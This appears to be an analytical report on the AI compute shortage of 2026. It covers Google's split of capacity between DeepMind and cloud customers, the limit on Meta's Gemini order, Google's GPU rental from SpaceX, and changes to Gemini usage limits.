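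Lack of money for computers was not the obstacle either. In its July results, Meta (2026) forecast capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion for 2026, having raised the bottom of the range from $125 billion. The Next Web gave $115 billion to $135 billion in June, probably from an older forecast, and another report gives only the top figure of $145 billion. The reported cloud contract with Google, at an average of $1.7 billion a year, would equal little more than 1% of the spending Meta forecast.

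Meta announced its plan to sell capacity about four months after Google turned down part of its order, and its supply could have changed in that time. New data centres open in large blocks, often before the company has enough work to fill them, so a company can be short of computing in spring and have some to spare by autumn. The plan may also refer to machines that are not yet running. Meta could also have had a surplus overall and still lacked the right chips for a particular job, because a cluster built to train one enormous model is not always well suited to answering millions of short requests.

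By July Meta also had more reason to earn money from idle machines, because its free cash flow had fallen so far. But each job it moves from Gemini to Muse Spark needs chips in data centres that Meta owns or rents, and leaves less capacity to sell.

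## How Google divides its computing capacity

Like Meta, Google can use a chip itself or sell time on it. Google's choice is harder because more groups need computing time, including its own researchers, users of its consumer products, and companies that buy Gemini or rent chips.

### Five claims on the same machines

Consumer products serve the most people. By July 2026, AI Mode, the conversational form of Google Search, had more than a billion monthly users and the Gemini app had 950 million, according to *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026). Google doesn't charge these users by the token, so it can't use token prices to limit demand, but it can reduce the cost of producing each answer. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in its *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that it had cut the cost of the main AI answers in Search by more than 30% since moving them to Gemini 3.

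Google uses another share of its computing capacity to provide Gemini through the API, the service Meta wanted more of. Google Cloud also needs machines to run the other developers' models it sells, including Claude.

Other cloud customers rent TPUs or Nvidia GPUs and run their own software on them. A customer who rents a machine for a year holds it all year, even when it is idle. Google runs Gemini on TPUs, so renting out TPUs reduces the capacity available for Gemini more directly than renting out GPUs does.

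In 2026 Google also began selling TPUs outright, for use in customers' own data centres. Each TPU sold uses up a scarce chip but none of Google's electricity or floor space. Sales reduce the computing Google can run if chips are the scarcest part of the supply chain, but may not if power is scarcest, because Google could not have powered the extra chips.

Finally, Google DeepMind, the company's AI research lab, needs chips to train new models and run experiments. Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for months. By July Google had begun pre-training Gemini 4, in what Pichai called the company's most ambitious run yet. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

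### What Alphabet reported

The press figures for the first quarter are correct. Alphabet reported cloud revenue of $20 billion and a backlog of $462 billion.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | $20.0 billion | $24.8 billion | $30.7 billion |
| Growth on a year earlier | 63% | 82% | 103% |
| Cloud backlog at the end of the quarter | $462 billion | $514 billion | $561 billion |
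| Alphabet's capital spending | $35.7 billion | about $45 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Tokens a minute through the API | 16 billion | 22 billion | 32 billion |

This report calculates Alphabet's second-quarter capital spending from two published figures. Marek Pokorný, an analyst at the investment firm Portu, put capital spending at about 37.5% of revenue, according to iDNES.cz's *Alphabet ve druhém čtvrtletí téměř zečtyřnásobil zisk, tržby překonaly odhady*. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud revenue growth in Q2 up 82%* gives revenue as $119.8 billion.

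Alphabet raised its forecast of 2026 capital spending twice. In April it raised the range from $175–185 billion to $180–190 billion, solely to include the newly acquired company Intersect. In July it raised the range again, to $195–205 billion. Alphabet kept that forecast in October and expected spending to rise significantly in 2027, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*. To meet the 2026 forecast, the company would have to spend $63–73 billion in the last three months of the year.

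This investment has used up Alphabet's spare cash. Free cash flow was $10.1 billion in the first quarter and minus $9.1 billion in the third, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*.

These totals don't show how much of the investment went to Cloud. Alphabet breaks the spending down by type of equipment. In the first quarter, about 60% of its investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and 40% on data centres and networking. Most of that equipment can serve Cloud, Search or research. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said the company charges infrastructure costs to its businesses according to what they consume, so it must track how much each one uses.

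Executives described a shortage every time Google reported results. Early in 2026, before the limit on Meta, Pichai told investors that he expected to "go through the year in a supply constrained way", according to CRN's *Google CEO On Being ‘Supply Constrained’*. In April, the company said the shortage had cost Cloud revenue and described demand for AI computing as unprecedented inside and outside Google. Ashkenazi said in July that capacity had grown a lot over three years but "the demand still outpaces that investment", according to ITPro's *Google Cloud's record results can't quiet concerns on AI spending*. In October, Pichai was still promising more capacity.

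The shortage is probably real, although executives have a motive to talk about it. Investors like to hear that a company can sell everything it makes, and in July Pichai called the constraint "a sign of momentum and rapid adoption". But Alphabet would risk legal trouble by misleading investors about it, and it was spending more cash than it earned to build capacity, which would make little sense if the shortage were invented.

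### Why a growing backlog does not prove a shortage

The backlog rises when Google signs new contracts and falls as Google delivers on old ones, so it can grow quickly even if Google has plenty of machines.

A customer that needs $2 billion of computing a year adds $2 billion to the backlog if it signs for one year and $10 billion if it signs for five, but Google needs the same number of machines this year either way. Customers who fear a shortage may well sign longer contracts, so a larger backlog can be connected to a shortage, but they may also sign them to get a discount.

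The backlog rose from about $240 billion to $462 billion in one quarter in early 2026, partly because Google included its new sales of TPU hardware. Much of the increase was for later years, and Alphabet expected most of the revenue from the TPU sales in 2027. It expected to deliver just over half of the whole backlog within 24 months, or about $29 billion a quarter. Google Cloud's total quarterly revenue had passed that level by the third quarter. Some of that revenue came from customers without long contracts, but the comparison suggests that Google could plausibly deliver what it had agreed to supply.

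Backlog is also a poor measure of scarcity. After nearly doubling in the first quarter, it grew by 11% in the second and 9% in the third, but Google did not report a corresponding easing of the shortage.

A seller can also be short of capacity without any effect on its backlog. If Google turned down part of Meta's order, that part didn't enter the backlog because Meta signed no contract for it. Customers who use more than they agreed to buy also take up capacity that isn't counted in the backlog. Google Cloud's customers exceeded their initial commitments by 45% in the first quarter and by more than 50% in the second.

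Pokorný argues that the backlog and the token counts indicate future returns, not returns already earned, and that much of the cost of the new capacity will appear in Alphabet's accounts only in later years.

### What the token counts show

Google reported API traffic of 10 billion, 16 billion and then 22 billion tokens a minute in successive quarterly results, so growth slowed from 60% to 38%. In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), writing for the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, took the slowdown as a sign that Gemini was losing ground.

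Google added 6 billion tokens a minute each time, but the percentage growth rate fell because the starting point was higher.

Even a real slowdown would be hard to interpret, because either customer demand or Google's capacity could be limiting the number of tokens served. A count of 22 billion tokens a minute, for example, could mean that customers requested 22 billion when Google could serve 30 billion, or that they requested 30 billion when Google could serve only 22 billion.

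Some evidence suggests weaker demand. Kan and colleagues call Gemini 3.5 Flash a flop and in August ranked Gemini eighth or ninth among model families, depending on how one counts. Google had planned to release a stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June but was still testing it in late July. The Decoder reported that Pichai acknowledged then that the next generation of leading models would need "much larger base models". Developers choosing a model for difficult work had good reasons to use another company's that summer.

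The evidence for limited supply is at least as good. Google was turning away business from Meta and restricting other customers, which it would be unlikely to do if it had suitable machines sitting idle. Pichai also reported very strong demand for the cheaper Flash models. Both explanations could be right, since customers might have wanted fewer tokens from Google's most expensive models than it could supply, and more from Flash.

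Token counts are also only a rough measure of computing. A unit of reserved throughput yields about 16 times as many tokens on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as on Gemini 3 Pro. The count can therefore rise greatly without new chips if customers move to smaller models, or stall even as Google adds machines if they move to larger ones.

Growth had picked up again by late October, when traffic had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. Google put the increase at 40%, according to AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter*, though the rounded figures give 45%.

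Part of the increase may have come from Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had launched about two weeks earlier. Argon processed 25 trillion tokens in its first 72 hours, or an average of 5.8 billion a minute, according to 龙 in *谷歌CEO最新访谈*. That was three times as many as Gemini 3 processed in the same period. It isn't clear how much of this use went through the API, and some of it must have replaced use of older models. But people used the better model heavily while Google was short of capacity, so both demand and supply probably affected the earlier counts.

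In April, 35 Google Cloud customers had each processed at least 10 trillion tokens over the previous 12 months, an average of 19 million a minute. The hypothetical social network that screens 100 million posts a day would easily qualify, at 36.5 trillion tokens a year. Meta, whose demand Google found exceptional, was probably among the 35 and perhaps near the top. By October there were about 75 such customers, according to Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*.

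### Who gets computing first

On the April call, the analyst Michael Nathanson asked Pichai how Google decides between its internal projects and its customers. Pichai said that Google starts with what DeepMind needs to train the most advanced models, then makes long-range plans for Search, YouTube and Cloud and divides its capacity among them. He presented this as planning rather than a fixed ranking of every request.

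Pichai was more explicit in a podcast interview published on 20 October. Google allocates computing capacity to DeepMind's research first, then plans for its other businesses, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). Cloud's share depends on forecasts, signs of customer demand and existing commitments. Pichai described the result as "forgoing short-term revenues". He did not estimate how much revenue Google had given up or how much capacity went to research.

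This order of priority puts most of the uncertainty on new requests. Suppose Google has 100 units of capacity and assigns 30 to research, 35 to its consumer products and 25 to cloud contracts it has already signed, leaving 10 for new requests. If research then needs 35 units, an increase of a sixth, the capacity left for new requests falls by half, to five units. The real proportions aren't public, but a large request like Meta's, arriving in early 2026 without a prior commitment, would have been one of these new requests.

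Google could not have fixed this shortage quickly by spending more. Pichai said in October that the computing available then reflected decisions he had made in 2024, and that Google plans two to three years ahead. Companies across the industry wish they had planned for twice as much. A new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity in 2027.

Although DeepMind has priority for computing, Bloomberg reported in May that Google's AI researchers had to wait in line for machines. One big training run can take most of a lab's share and leave hundreds of people competing for the rest.

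The rest of the evidence on these queues is less direct. Kan and colleagues, who are judging DeepMind from outside, give poor allocation of computing as one reason for their low opinion of it. Pichai said in the October interview that some constraint is good even for AI researchers, because it pushes them towards more efficient methods. He acknowledged that they face limits, but not that the limits had harmed their work.

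### The case that Google sold too much

Kan and colleagues argue almost the opposite of what Pichai said in October. They claim that Google Cloud won an internal fight with DeepMind over computing capacity, and that Google sold huge amounts of it to Gemini's strongest competitors under long contracts. They published this on 7 August, two days after Google replaced DeepMind's leadership and several senior researchers left to start a company.

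Their main evidence is a set of estimates:

- Google is selling Anthropic more than 20% of all the TPUs it will ship between July 2026 and the end of 2027.
- It already rents hundreds of thousands more to Anthropic.
- It has committed to rent many hundreds of thousands more to Anthropic and Meta over six quarters.
- Its backlog includes more than $150 billion of TPU systems.

The last estimate would be about 29% of the second-quarter backlog, which fits Alphabet's statement that most of the backlog is ordinary cloud contracts. At the firm's price of about $35 billion per gigawatt of systems, the estimate would represent more than four gigawatts of computing.

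SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells detailed versions of these estimates to subscribers, and the article repeatedly directs readers to its paid products. A dramatic verdict on a famous company is also good advertising. The numbers may still be right, since customers pay for accuracy, but neither Google nor Anthropic has confirmed them.

Kan and colleagues' estimate that Gemini's annualised revenue was $12 billion in the second quarter can be roughly checked. If that covers only the API, it comes to about $1.04 per million tokens at 22 billion tokens a minute. That is below even the list price for input on Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it is believable if customers use many cheaper models, get discounts and send far more text than they receive.

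The firm compares that $12 billion with the more than $73 billion a year that it expects Google Cloud to earn from other companies' AI work by the end of 2027, plus another $120 billion from TPU sales. Those figures help explain why Google would sell hardware. Kan and colleagues object mainly to the terms. They say that Meta and SpaceX can take back the spare computing they rent out and use it for research, while Google cannot recover what it has sold. A company that expects AI research to become much more valuable should care a lot about being able to take its computing back.

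Thomas Kurian, Google Cloud's chief executive, had already been asked why Google sold computing to Anthropic, which competes with Gemini. He said this followed from Google being a "platform company", Kan and colleagues report. He has also argued that TPUs should become general-purpose infrastructure for customers as varied as the investment firm Citadel and the US Department of Energy. If Google refused to serve competitors, it would lose business, and other customers might wonder whether it would one day refuse them too.

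Pichai gave a financial version of this defence in April, when he said that selling TPUs brings economies of scale across Google's computing and helps it invest in the next generation. Higher volumes spread the cost of designing a chip, and sales to Anthropic help pay for machines that DeepMind uses. This is a good argument if Google's research is limited by money, but a much weaker one if it is limited by chips, because Google can't use the revenue from a TPU sold in 2026 to buy an extra one until the factories have room to make it.

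Ming-Chi Kuo, a supply-chain analyst, expects orders from OpenAI and Anthropic to keep an older generation of TPUs in heavy use while Google moves its own expansion to a newer one, according to Asianet Newsable's *More Pain For NVDA?*. His estimate partly supports Google's position because, if he is right, Google will keep many of the best chips for itself.

Kuo's totals suggest a tighter supply. He estimates that Anthropic will want about 14 million TPUs across 2028 and 2029 and OpenAI 12 million, while shipments in those years will total 30 million to 33 million. That would leave only 4 million to 7 million for Google and everyone else. Either production will be higher than he expects or these customers won't get everything they want.

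The firm's forecasts have had mixed results so far. Google Cloud's growth accelerated from 82% to 103%, as the firm expected. Kurian said TPU systems contributed meaningfully in the third quarter, but that growth without them was also very strong. By then, Google Cloud had more than 100 significant TPU customers.

The forecast for Gemini now looks much less accurate. Kan and colleagues wrote that Google's chance of having the best model again had dropped to zero and that they did not expect Gemini 4 to reverse the decline. Two months later, Google launched Argon, and developers' use of it in the first week grew three and a half times as fast as their use of Gemini 3 had, according to The Free Press Journal. This growth shows that developers still wanted Gemini and that DeepMind had enough computing capacity to train a model they liked, however much Google had sold to its competitors. It doesn't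 prove that Argon is the best model, since price and availability also affect usage.

### Three explanations of the limit on Meta

Google says it faced a physical shortage of computing capacity. Pichai predicted the shortage before March, repeated the prediction through the year, and said that Google rented short-term capacity elsewhere to help some customers. SpaceX was one supplier. Google was very probably short, because a company with suitable chips to spare would have little reason to rent more.

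However, a shortage alone doesn't explain why Meta was among the customers that didn't get all the capacity they wanted. Google's API traffic rose by 6 billion tokens a minute between its results for late 2025 and those for the first quarter of 2026. If Meta's unfilled request was 160 million tokens a minute, or 1% of the traffic in April, Google could have supplied it with less than 3% of that growth. A request ten times as large would have taken about 27%. Unless Meta's request was enormous, Google could have filled it by giving others less.

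Google's choice to commit capacity elsewhere is therefore part of the explanation, but Google may have made that choice well before March. By the time Meta asked for more, DeepMind already had training plans and other customers had contracts. A salesperson could truthfully tell Meta that Google could not supply the capacity, even though Google could have supplied it if it had signed fewer contracts the year before.

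TPU sales are unlikely to have caused the limit. On the April call, Alphabet said it was about to begin delivering TPUs to customers' own data centres. Kan and colleagues estimate that TPU sales brought in about $1.2 billion in the second quarter, which is only around 34 megawatts of systems at the price they use. The large deliveries to Anthropic come later. Google may have set aside some chips early, but these sales are much more likely to restrict Gemini customers in 2027 than in March 2026.

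Rented TPUs fit the timing better, because Google was already running them for Anthropic and others. Meta's TPU rental may have mattered too, but no one has published how many TPUs Meta was using in March, if any.

Reluctance to supply a rival is the weakest explanation for the limit on Meta. Google had a possible motive, because the two companies compete for advertising and for users of AI assistants. But Google also restricted other customers, and it has agreed to supply Anthropic, whose models compete with Gemini much more directly than Meta's do. Anthropic is an imperfect comparison because Alphabet reportedly owns about 9.9% of it and gains when it does well. Google has also agreed to supply Meta with TPUs, which Meta can use to run models that compete with Gemini.

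Google probably didn't limit Gemini to hold Meta back, since it was also supplying Meta with chips. Chips help Meta become independent, whereas selling it Gemini brings Google revenue and keeps Meta dependent. The limit gave Meta one more reason to move its work to Muse Spark.

Neither Nusca nor the other accounts of the Financial Times article mention a competition complaint by Meta. This counts only slightly against the rivalry explanation, because Meta also wants Google's chips and might keep a grievance private. A better test would be to compare Meta with a customer that doesn't compete with Google and placed a similar order at about the same time. If Google filled that order in full on the same terms, rivalry would look much more likely.

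## Google's rental of computing capacity from SpaceX

On 5 June 2026, while the limit on Meta was in force, Google agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX. SpaceX had merged in February with xAI, which develops the Grok models and built the Colossus data centres around Memphis, Tennessee. Google was therefore renting from a competitor, as Anthropic had done a month earlier.

### The terms

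SpaceX disclosed the contract in a regulatory filing because it was about to go public. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, according to the filing text quoted in Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026). The fee covers the GPUs, ordinary processors, memory and related components. Capacity was to build up through September at a reduced fee not given in the filing.

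The full fees for the 33 months from October 2026 to June 2029 come to $30.4 billion. This matches the total of about $30 billion in Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026).

SpaceX had until 30 September to provide all the GPUs, plus a one-month grace period. After that, Google could end the contract, or keep the GPUs it had received and pay proportionately less, according to Virginia Business. From the end of December, either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice.

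That last clause makes $30 billion a poor measure of what Google has promised. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the firm commitment at no more than about $5.5 billion, which is three months of fees to the end of December and three more during the notice period. Cape Fear Advisors also argues that the committed months in SpaceX's two big contracts are the cheaper ramp-up months, but this is true only of Anthropic's contract, because Google's full fee starts in October. Google would owe billions of dollars even if it left at the first opportunity, so Constellation Research goes too far in calling the deals non-binding.

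The clause also protects SpaceX. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the same clause in Anthropic's contract because it "might need it back" if computing became very scarce. Either company could also give notice in order to renegotiate the price of the same machines, SpaceX if market rents rise and Google if they fall.

Google's GPUs are probably at Colossus II, the newer of the two Colossus sites. SpaceX did not say which data centre Google would use, according to *Google will pay SpaceX $920M per month for compute* (2026), and Musk had earlier suggested keeping Colossus II for xAI. But in August SpaceX (2026) told investors that its second-quarter cloud contracts covered both sites, and Anthropic had reportedly taken all of the older one.

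### Why Google rented

A Google Cloud spokesperson said the company wanted "bridge capacity to meet surging customer demand" for Gemini Enterprise, its platform for AI agents, according to Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute*. Bridge capacity is temporary capacity used until a company's own machines are ready. The spokesperson also said demand had been higher than Google expected. Google builds data centres too slowly to have made up the shortfall by autumn. SpaceX builds faster, and says it once brought a cluster at Colossus II online in 91 days.

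The deal still surprised people because Google is, by some estimates, the world's largest owner of AI computing. Even the largest owner can have no capacity to spare, and designing its own chips doesn't free Google from the shortage, since TPUs depend on much the same supply chain as GPUs. Musk told analysts in August that memory was the limiting factor for the industry, with output growing by about 20% a year and demand by about 200%. He was selling computing and had reason to stress its scarcity, but Heim's account of the memory makers supports him. By renting, Google could use chips and memory that another buyer had already secured.

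The exit clause also suits a temporary arrangement. If Google's own data centres open on schedule, it can stop paying SpaceX in spring 2027. If they are late, or demand again exceeds the forecast, it can keep the machines until mid-2029 unless SpaceX wants them back.

### Running Gemini on Nvidia chips

Moving a large model such as Gemini from TPUs to GPUs takes significant engineering work. Google writes its models in JAX, a programming framework, and a compiler translates the same code into instructions for either kind of chip. But the translated code often runs too slowly on GPUs to justify the cost of renting them.

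Much of the speed comes from routines that engineers hand-tune for one chip design. A TPU does most of its computation in a few large grids of multipliers, while a GPU spreads it over more than a hundred smaller processors, each with a little fast memory of its own. A routine that keeps a TPU's grids busy can leave much of a GPU idle, so engineers have to rewrite the most heavily used routines for the GPU.

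They also have to divide the model among chips differently. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), each stored in one byte, would fill 1,000 gigabytes before processing any customer's text. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server of eight holds 640 gigabytes and the model would need two servers. Eight of the later H200s hold 1,128 gigabytes, so the model would fit in one server with a little room left for customers' text. The number of servers affects speed because chips in the same server exchange data much faster than chips in different servers. Google's TPUs have direct links across far larger groups, so a layout designed for them may not suit either kind of Nvidia server.

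The two kinds of chip also round numbers slightly differently. This occasionally changes the model's next word, and the rest of the answer can then diverge. Google would have to retest the model's quality before serving paying customers from the new machines.

Google had done some of this work before. In 2025 it began offering Gemini to organisations that wanted to run it in their own data centres, on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It would still have to adapt each new model.

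Google could also use SpaceX's GPUs without running Gemini on them. Google Cloud sells other developers' models, some of which can run on either GPUs or Google's TPUs. If Google moved some of these models from its TPUs to SpaceX's GPUs in Memphis, it could use the freed TPUs for Gemini. This would avoid most of the engineering needed to run Gemini on GPUs and keep Gemini's parameters, which are among Google's most valuable secrets, off a competitor's premises.

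Google hasn't said which approach it chose. It cited Gemini Enterprise as the reason for the deal, but didn't say which models or types of work would move to the rented capacity. TechRepublic's *Google-SpaceX $30B Compute Deal Raises Cloud Buyer Questions* (2026) points out that Google also didn't say whether the contract would add to the computing capacity that other Google Cloud customers can rent.

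### The price per GPU

Google pays $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, which is about $8,360 per GPU per month, or about $11.50 an hour. The filing's description of the equipment does not name a chip model, so this rate cannot be compared with the market price for the same chip. Constellation Research has to assume that Google is getting Nvidia's more expensive chips.

The closest comparison is Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, which costs $1.25 billion a month. Its price per GPU depends on which GPU count is right. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports roughly 325,000 across the Colossus data centres, while Bavto (2026) reports more than 220,000, all at the older site.

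| Contract | GPUs | Per GPU per month | Per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 110,000 | $8,360 | $11.46 |
| Anthropic, higher count | 325,000 | $3,850 | $5.27 |
| Anthropic, lower count | 220,000 | $5,680 | $7.78 |

The higher count is probably right. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic's fee pays for capacity at both sites, but the lower count covers only one. If the higher count is right, Google is paying more than twice as much per GPU as Anthropic.

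Newer chips could explain the whole difference in price. The older site has a mixture of H100, H200 and GB200 chips, according to Saleem, who also repeats a rumor that xAI had trouble training Grok on the mixture. If 220,000 of Anthropic's GPUs were there and the other 105,000 were newer ones at Colossus II, the newer ones would cost $878 million a month at Google's rate. That would leave $372 million for the rest, or about $2.30 per GPU-hour, a believable bulk price for mostly H100s and H200s. Newer chips also produce far more tokens, so Google might pay no more per token than Anthropic does.

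Scarcity may have raised the price too. Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, said in August that each agreement had been more favourable to SpaceX than the last. He also said that the company was recovering the cost of new computing equipment in less than a year.

Google's contract is consistent with that. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 110,000 GPUs need about a fifth of a gigawatt. At $35 billion per gigawatt, the price SemiAnalysis uses for TPU systems, the equipment would cost about $7 billion. Google's fees would cover that in under eight months, not counting SpaceX's running costs, and over the full term Google would pay more than four times the cost of the equipment. Renting at that price is a bad way to get computing capacity for three years, but it may be reasonable for six months if Google would otherwise have to turn customers away.

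Google may not recover the rent from customers. The rent is $11 billion a year, nearly as much as SemiAnalysis's $12 billion estimate of Gemini's annualised revenue. That estimate implies revenue of roughly $1.04 per million tokens. At that rate, the rented GPUs would have to process about 20 billion tokens a minute to cover the rent, or about 3,000 a second on each GPU, without pause. They could reach that speed running a small model on long documents, but probably not running a very large one that generates long answers. Google might accept a loss for a while, because a business that builds its agents on another company's model may not return to Gemini.

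### Delivery

Google seems to have received little or no capacity by early August. Johnsen said on 4 August that the deals with Google and Anthropic would "start to ramp either later this quarter or in October". Anthropic's capacity had been due to build up in May and June, so the remark fits Google's contract better than Anthropic's.

SpaceX was earning revenue from Google's contract by 20 October, according to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, so at least some of the capacity had very probably arrived. The revenue doesn't establish that all 110,000 GPUs were running by the 30 September deadline, and the grace period then had more than a week left.

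SpaceX's computing sites grew from 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June to 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*. That increase was more than the 0.2 gigawatts or so that Google needed, but the same sites also served Anthropic, a third customer called Reflection AI, and Grok.

SpaceX's revenue is a less useful guide. Its AI business took in $7.6 billion in the third quarter, up from $2.6 billion in the second. Anthropic's full fee would account for $3.75 billion of the third-quarter total. The rest came from sources including Grok, the social network X and the newly acquired coding company Cursor. Google was due to pay only the reduced fee before October.

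### Google's shortage and Meta's order

The contract is some of the best evidence that Google was short of capacity. It is stronger evidence than executives' statements because Google committed to pay as much as $5.5 billion in rent to a competitor that can take the machines back. However, Google has been a SpaceX shareholder since 2015, and a large contract announced a week before the shares began trading could have raised the value of its stake. This might have affected the timing of the announcement, but it is hard to believe that Google would rent 110,000 GPUs it didn't need for that reason.

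The rental is better evidence that Google was short of computing capacity in the summer than in March. Google signed the deal about three months after it turned down part of Meta's order, and said it needed the capacity because of unexpected demand for Gemini Enterprise. Some of that demand may have appeared only in the spring.

Whether any of the new capacity was meant for customers like Meta depends partly on what Google meant by "Gemini Enterprise". Google introduced a product for large businesses under that name in October 2025, but now also uses the name for the successor to Vertex AI, which serves API customers. If the spokesperson meant only the earlier product, Meta could benefit only indirectly, from TPUs that Google freed by moving other work to Memphis, and Google might give those TPUs to DeepMind instead.

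The capacity also came too late for the projects that the limit had delayed. If it started arriving after early August, Meta had already been short of capacity for about five months.

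## Limits on other Gemini users

Months before Google turned down part of Meta's order, it reduced free access to its AI products. In 2025 free users of the Gemini app had five prompts a day on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 100 on the AI Pro plan and 500 on AI Ultra, according to Android Central's *Google breaks down Gemini’s daily limits for prompts and image creation*. Free users also got five prompts a day on Gemini 3 Pro when Google released it on 18 November. Within days Google replaced this allowance with "basic access", a daily limit that varied with demand, according to Gadget Hacks' *Google Cuts Gemini 3 Free Access After Demand Surge*. It also cut free users from three images a day to two and temporarily removed their access to some features of NotebookLM, its research tool. Paying subscribers kept their allowances.

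Gadget Hacks thought higher free limits might return in early January, but in April 2026 Google's help page still listed only "basic access" to its Pro model for free users. Google also warned there that limits could change without notice because of capacity constraints, and that people without a Pro or Ultra plan might be affected first. That group included subscribers to AI Plus, the cheapest paid plan. App users could therefore find out roughly what priority they had, but Google has never published an order of priority for buyers as large as Meta.

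Google eased some limits that winter. Subscribers had previously had one daily allowance for both its Pro model and a faster reasoning model called Thinking. In January, Google split the allowance and gave AI Pro subscribers 100 Pro prompts and 300 Thinking prompts a day, according to Shrivastava's *Google revises Gemini 3 Thinking, Pro model limits for all users*.

### From counting prompts to counting computing

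In May 2026 Google replaced Gemini's daily prompt limits with limits based on the computing each user consumes. Under a daily limit, a question about the weather counts the same as a request to analyse a 150-page contract. The computing used depends on the complexity of the prompt, the features used and the length of the chat. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit. Video, images, music, long research reports and the Pro model use it up faster. Users under 18 kept their old limits.

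Long chats take a lot of computing power because the model reprocesses the earlier conversation with each new question. By the fortieth question, it is also processing 39 earlier questions and answers.

Google has not published its formula, but its token prices give a rough idea of it. The table compares three hypothetical ways of asking 40 questions. It assumes that each question is 200 tokens, each answer is 400 tokens, and an output token costs six times as much as an input token, as on Gemini 3.5 Flash. A 150-page file is about 100,000 tokens, based on Google's estimate of 1,500 pages per million tokens.

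| Use | Tokens the model reads | Cost, in input tokens | Cost if repeated text is 90% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 separate chats | 8,000 | 104,000 | 104,000 |
| One long chat | 476,000 | 572,000 | 151,000 |
| One long chat about a 150-page file | 4,476,000 | 4,572,000 | 641,000 |

The long chat costs 5.5 times as much as the separate ones, and the chat about the file costs 44 times as much. The last column applies the discount that Google gives developers for stored text, according to Google's *Gemini API optimization and inference*. This lowers the ratios to about 1.5 and 6. It isn't clear whether the app's limits reflect a similar saving, but either way users can make an allowance last longer by starting a new chat for each subject.

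Google defined each plan's allowance as a multiple of the free allowance, for which it gave no figure. The prices below come from 9to5Google's *Gemini’s new usage limits are live, and users already seem frustrated* (May 2026).

| Plan | Monthly price | Allowance, with free use as 1 | Allowance per $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Plus | $7.99 | 2 | 2.5 |
| AI Pro | $19.99 | 4 | 2.0 |
| AI Ultra, lower tier | $100 | 20 | 2.0 |
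| AI Ultra, higher tier | $200 | 80 | 4.0 |

Subscribers complained that Google compared AI Pro with the free plan rather than with what AI Pro had offered before. Some found that a single prompt to the new Gemini 3.5 Flash used a few per cent of their five-hour allowance. At 4% a prompt, 25 prompts would use up the allowance. AI Pro also no longer included 1,000 monthly credits for extra use, and Google sold credits separately, according to an email quoted in *Usage limits in gemini ai pro*.

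Google loosened some limits within days. It permanently tripled those in Antigravity, its coding tool. According to Li (2026), in *Google adjusts Gemini’s new usage limits in response to complaints*, it then capped how much of an allowance one Pro prompt could use, promised not to charge for failed requests and made prompts to its small Flash-Lite model free. Ultra subscribers could make twice as many videos with its Omni model as before.

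### Tighter limits in the autumn

On 2 September, Google extended the new system to Gemini Notebook, a tool for working with a user's own sources. Users who reach the limit can postpone heavy jobs, such as video summaries, which then run automatically later (Shin, 2026, *We’re introducing flexible usage limits for Gemini Notebook*). The cheaper options Google sells to businesses queue work in much the same way.

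From 9 October, Google also limited free users to Flash-Lite, according to TechRadar's *If you're on the free or Plus tiers for Google AI*. It planned to remove the Pro models from AI Plus subscribers too, but later told them this would happen on 13 November, as Sharma (2026) reported in *Google is now emailing Gemini subscribers about a change*. To keep those models, they had to move from a $4.99 plan to one at $19.99. AI Pro subscribers gained Deep Think, a slower mode for hard problems. Google also planned to let users choose how much effort a model puts in, with more effort using up their allowance faster, according to Mehta (2026) in *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans*.

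The latest reported cut affected Google's most expensive plans. According to McNeal (2026), in *Google AI Ultra users cry foul over 40% cut to usage limits*, one subscriber calculated that the weekly allowance on the higher Ultra tier fell by roughly 40% after limits reset on 1 December, from about 2,200 units to nearly 1,300. The subscriber devised the unit, based on what the same use would cost through the API. The lower tier's new figure was 325 units, a quarter of the higher tier's. This matches the ratio Google published in May, which makes the measurements a little more credible.

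Part of the drop may have an innocent explanation. An introductory discount on a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, ended on 30 November. If Google had been counting Carbon usage against the allowance at a 40% discount while the subscriber counted it at full price, the end of the discount would have looked like a 40% cut. McNeal doesn't give the size of the discount. He also reports that Google had removed two other models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Argon, which left subscribers with models that use more tokens. The five-hour limit apparently became looser at the same time, since the subscriber found it no longer acted as a hard cap.

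### Developers and business customers

Small developers usually buy Gemini through Google AI Studio, a website for building software on the models, rather than through Google Cloud. Google limits each of their projects by requests per minute, input tokens per minute and requests per day. A project allowed 20 requests a minute gets an error on the twenty-first, even if it has used few tokens. In AI Studio, error 429 can mean that the customer has reached its own limit, whereas on Google Cloud's pay-as-you-go service it means that the shared pool is busy.

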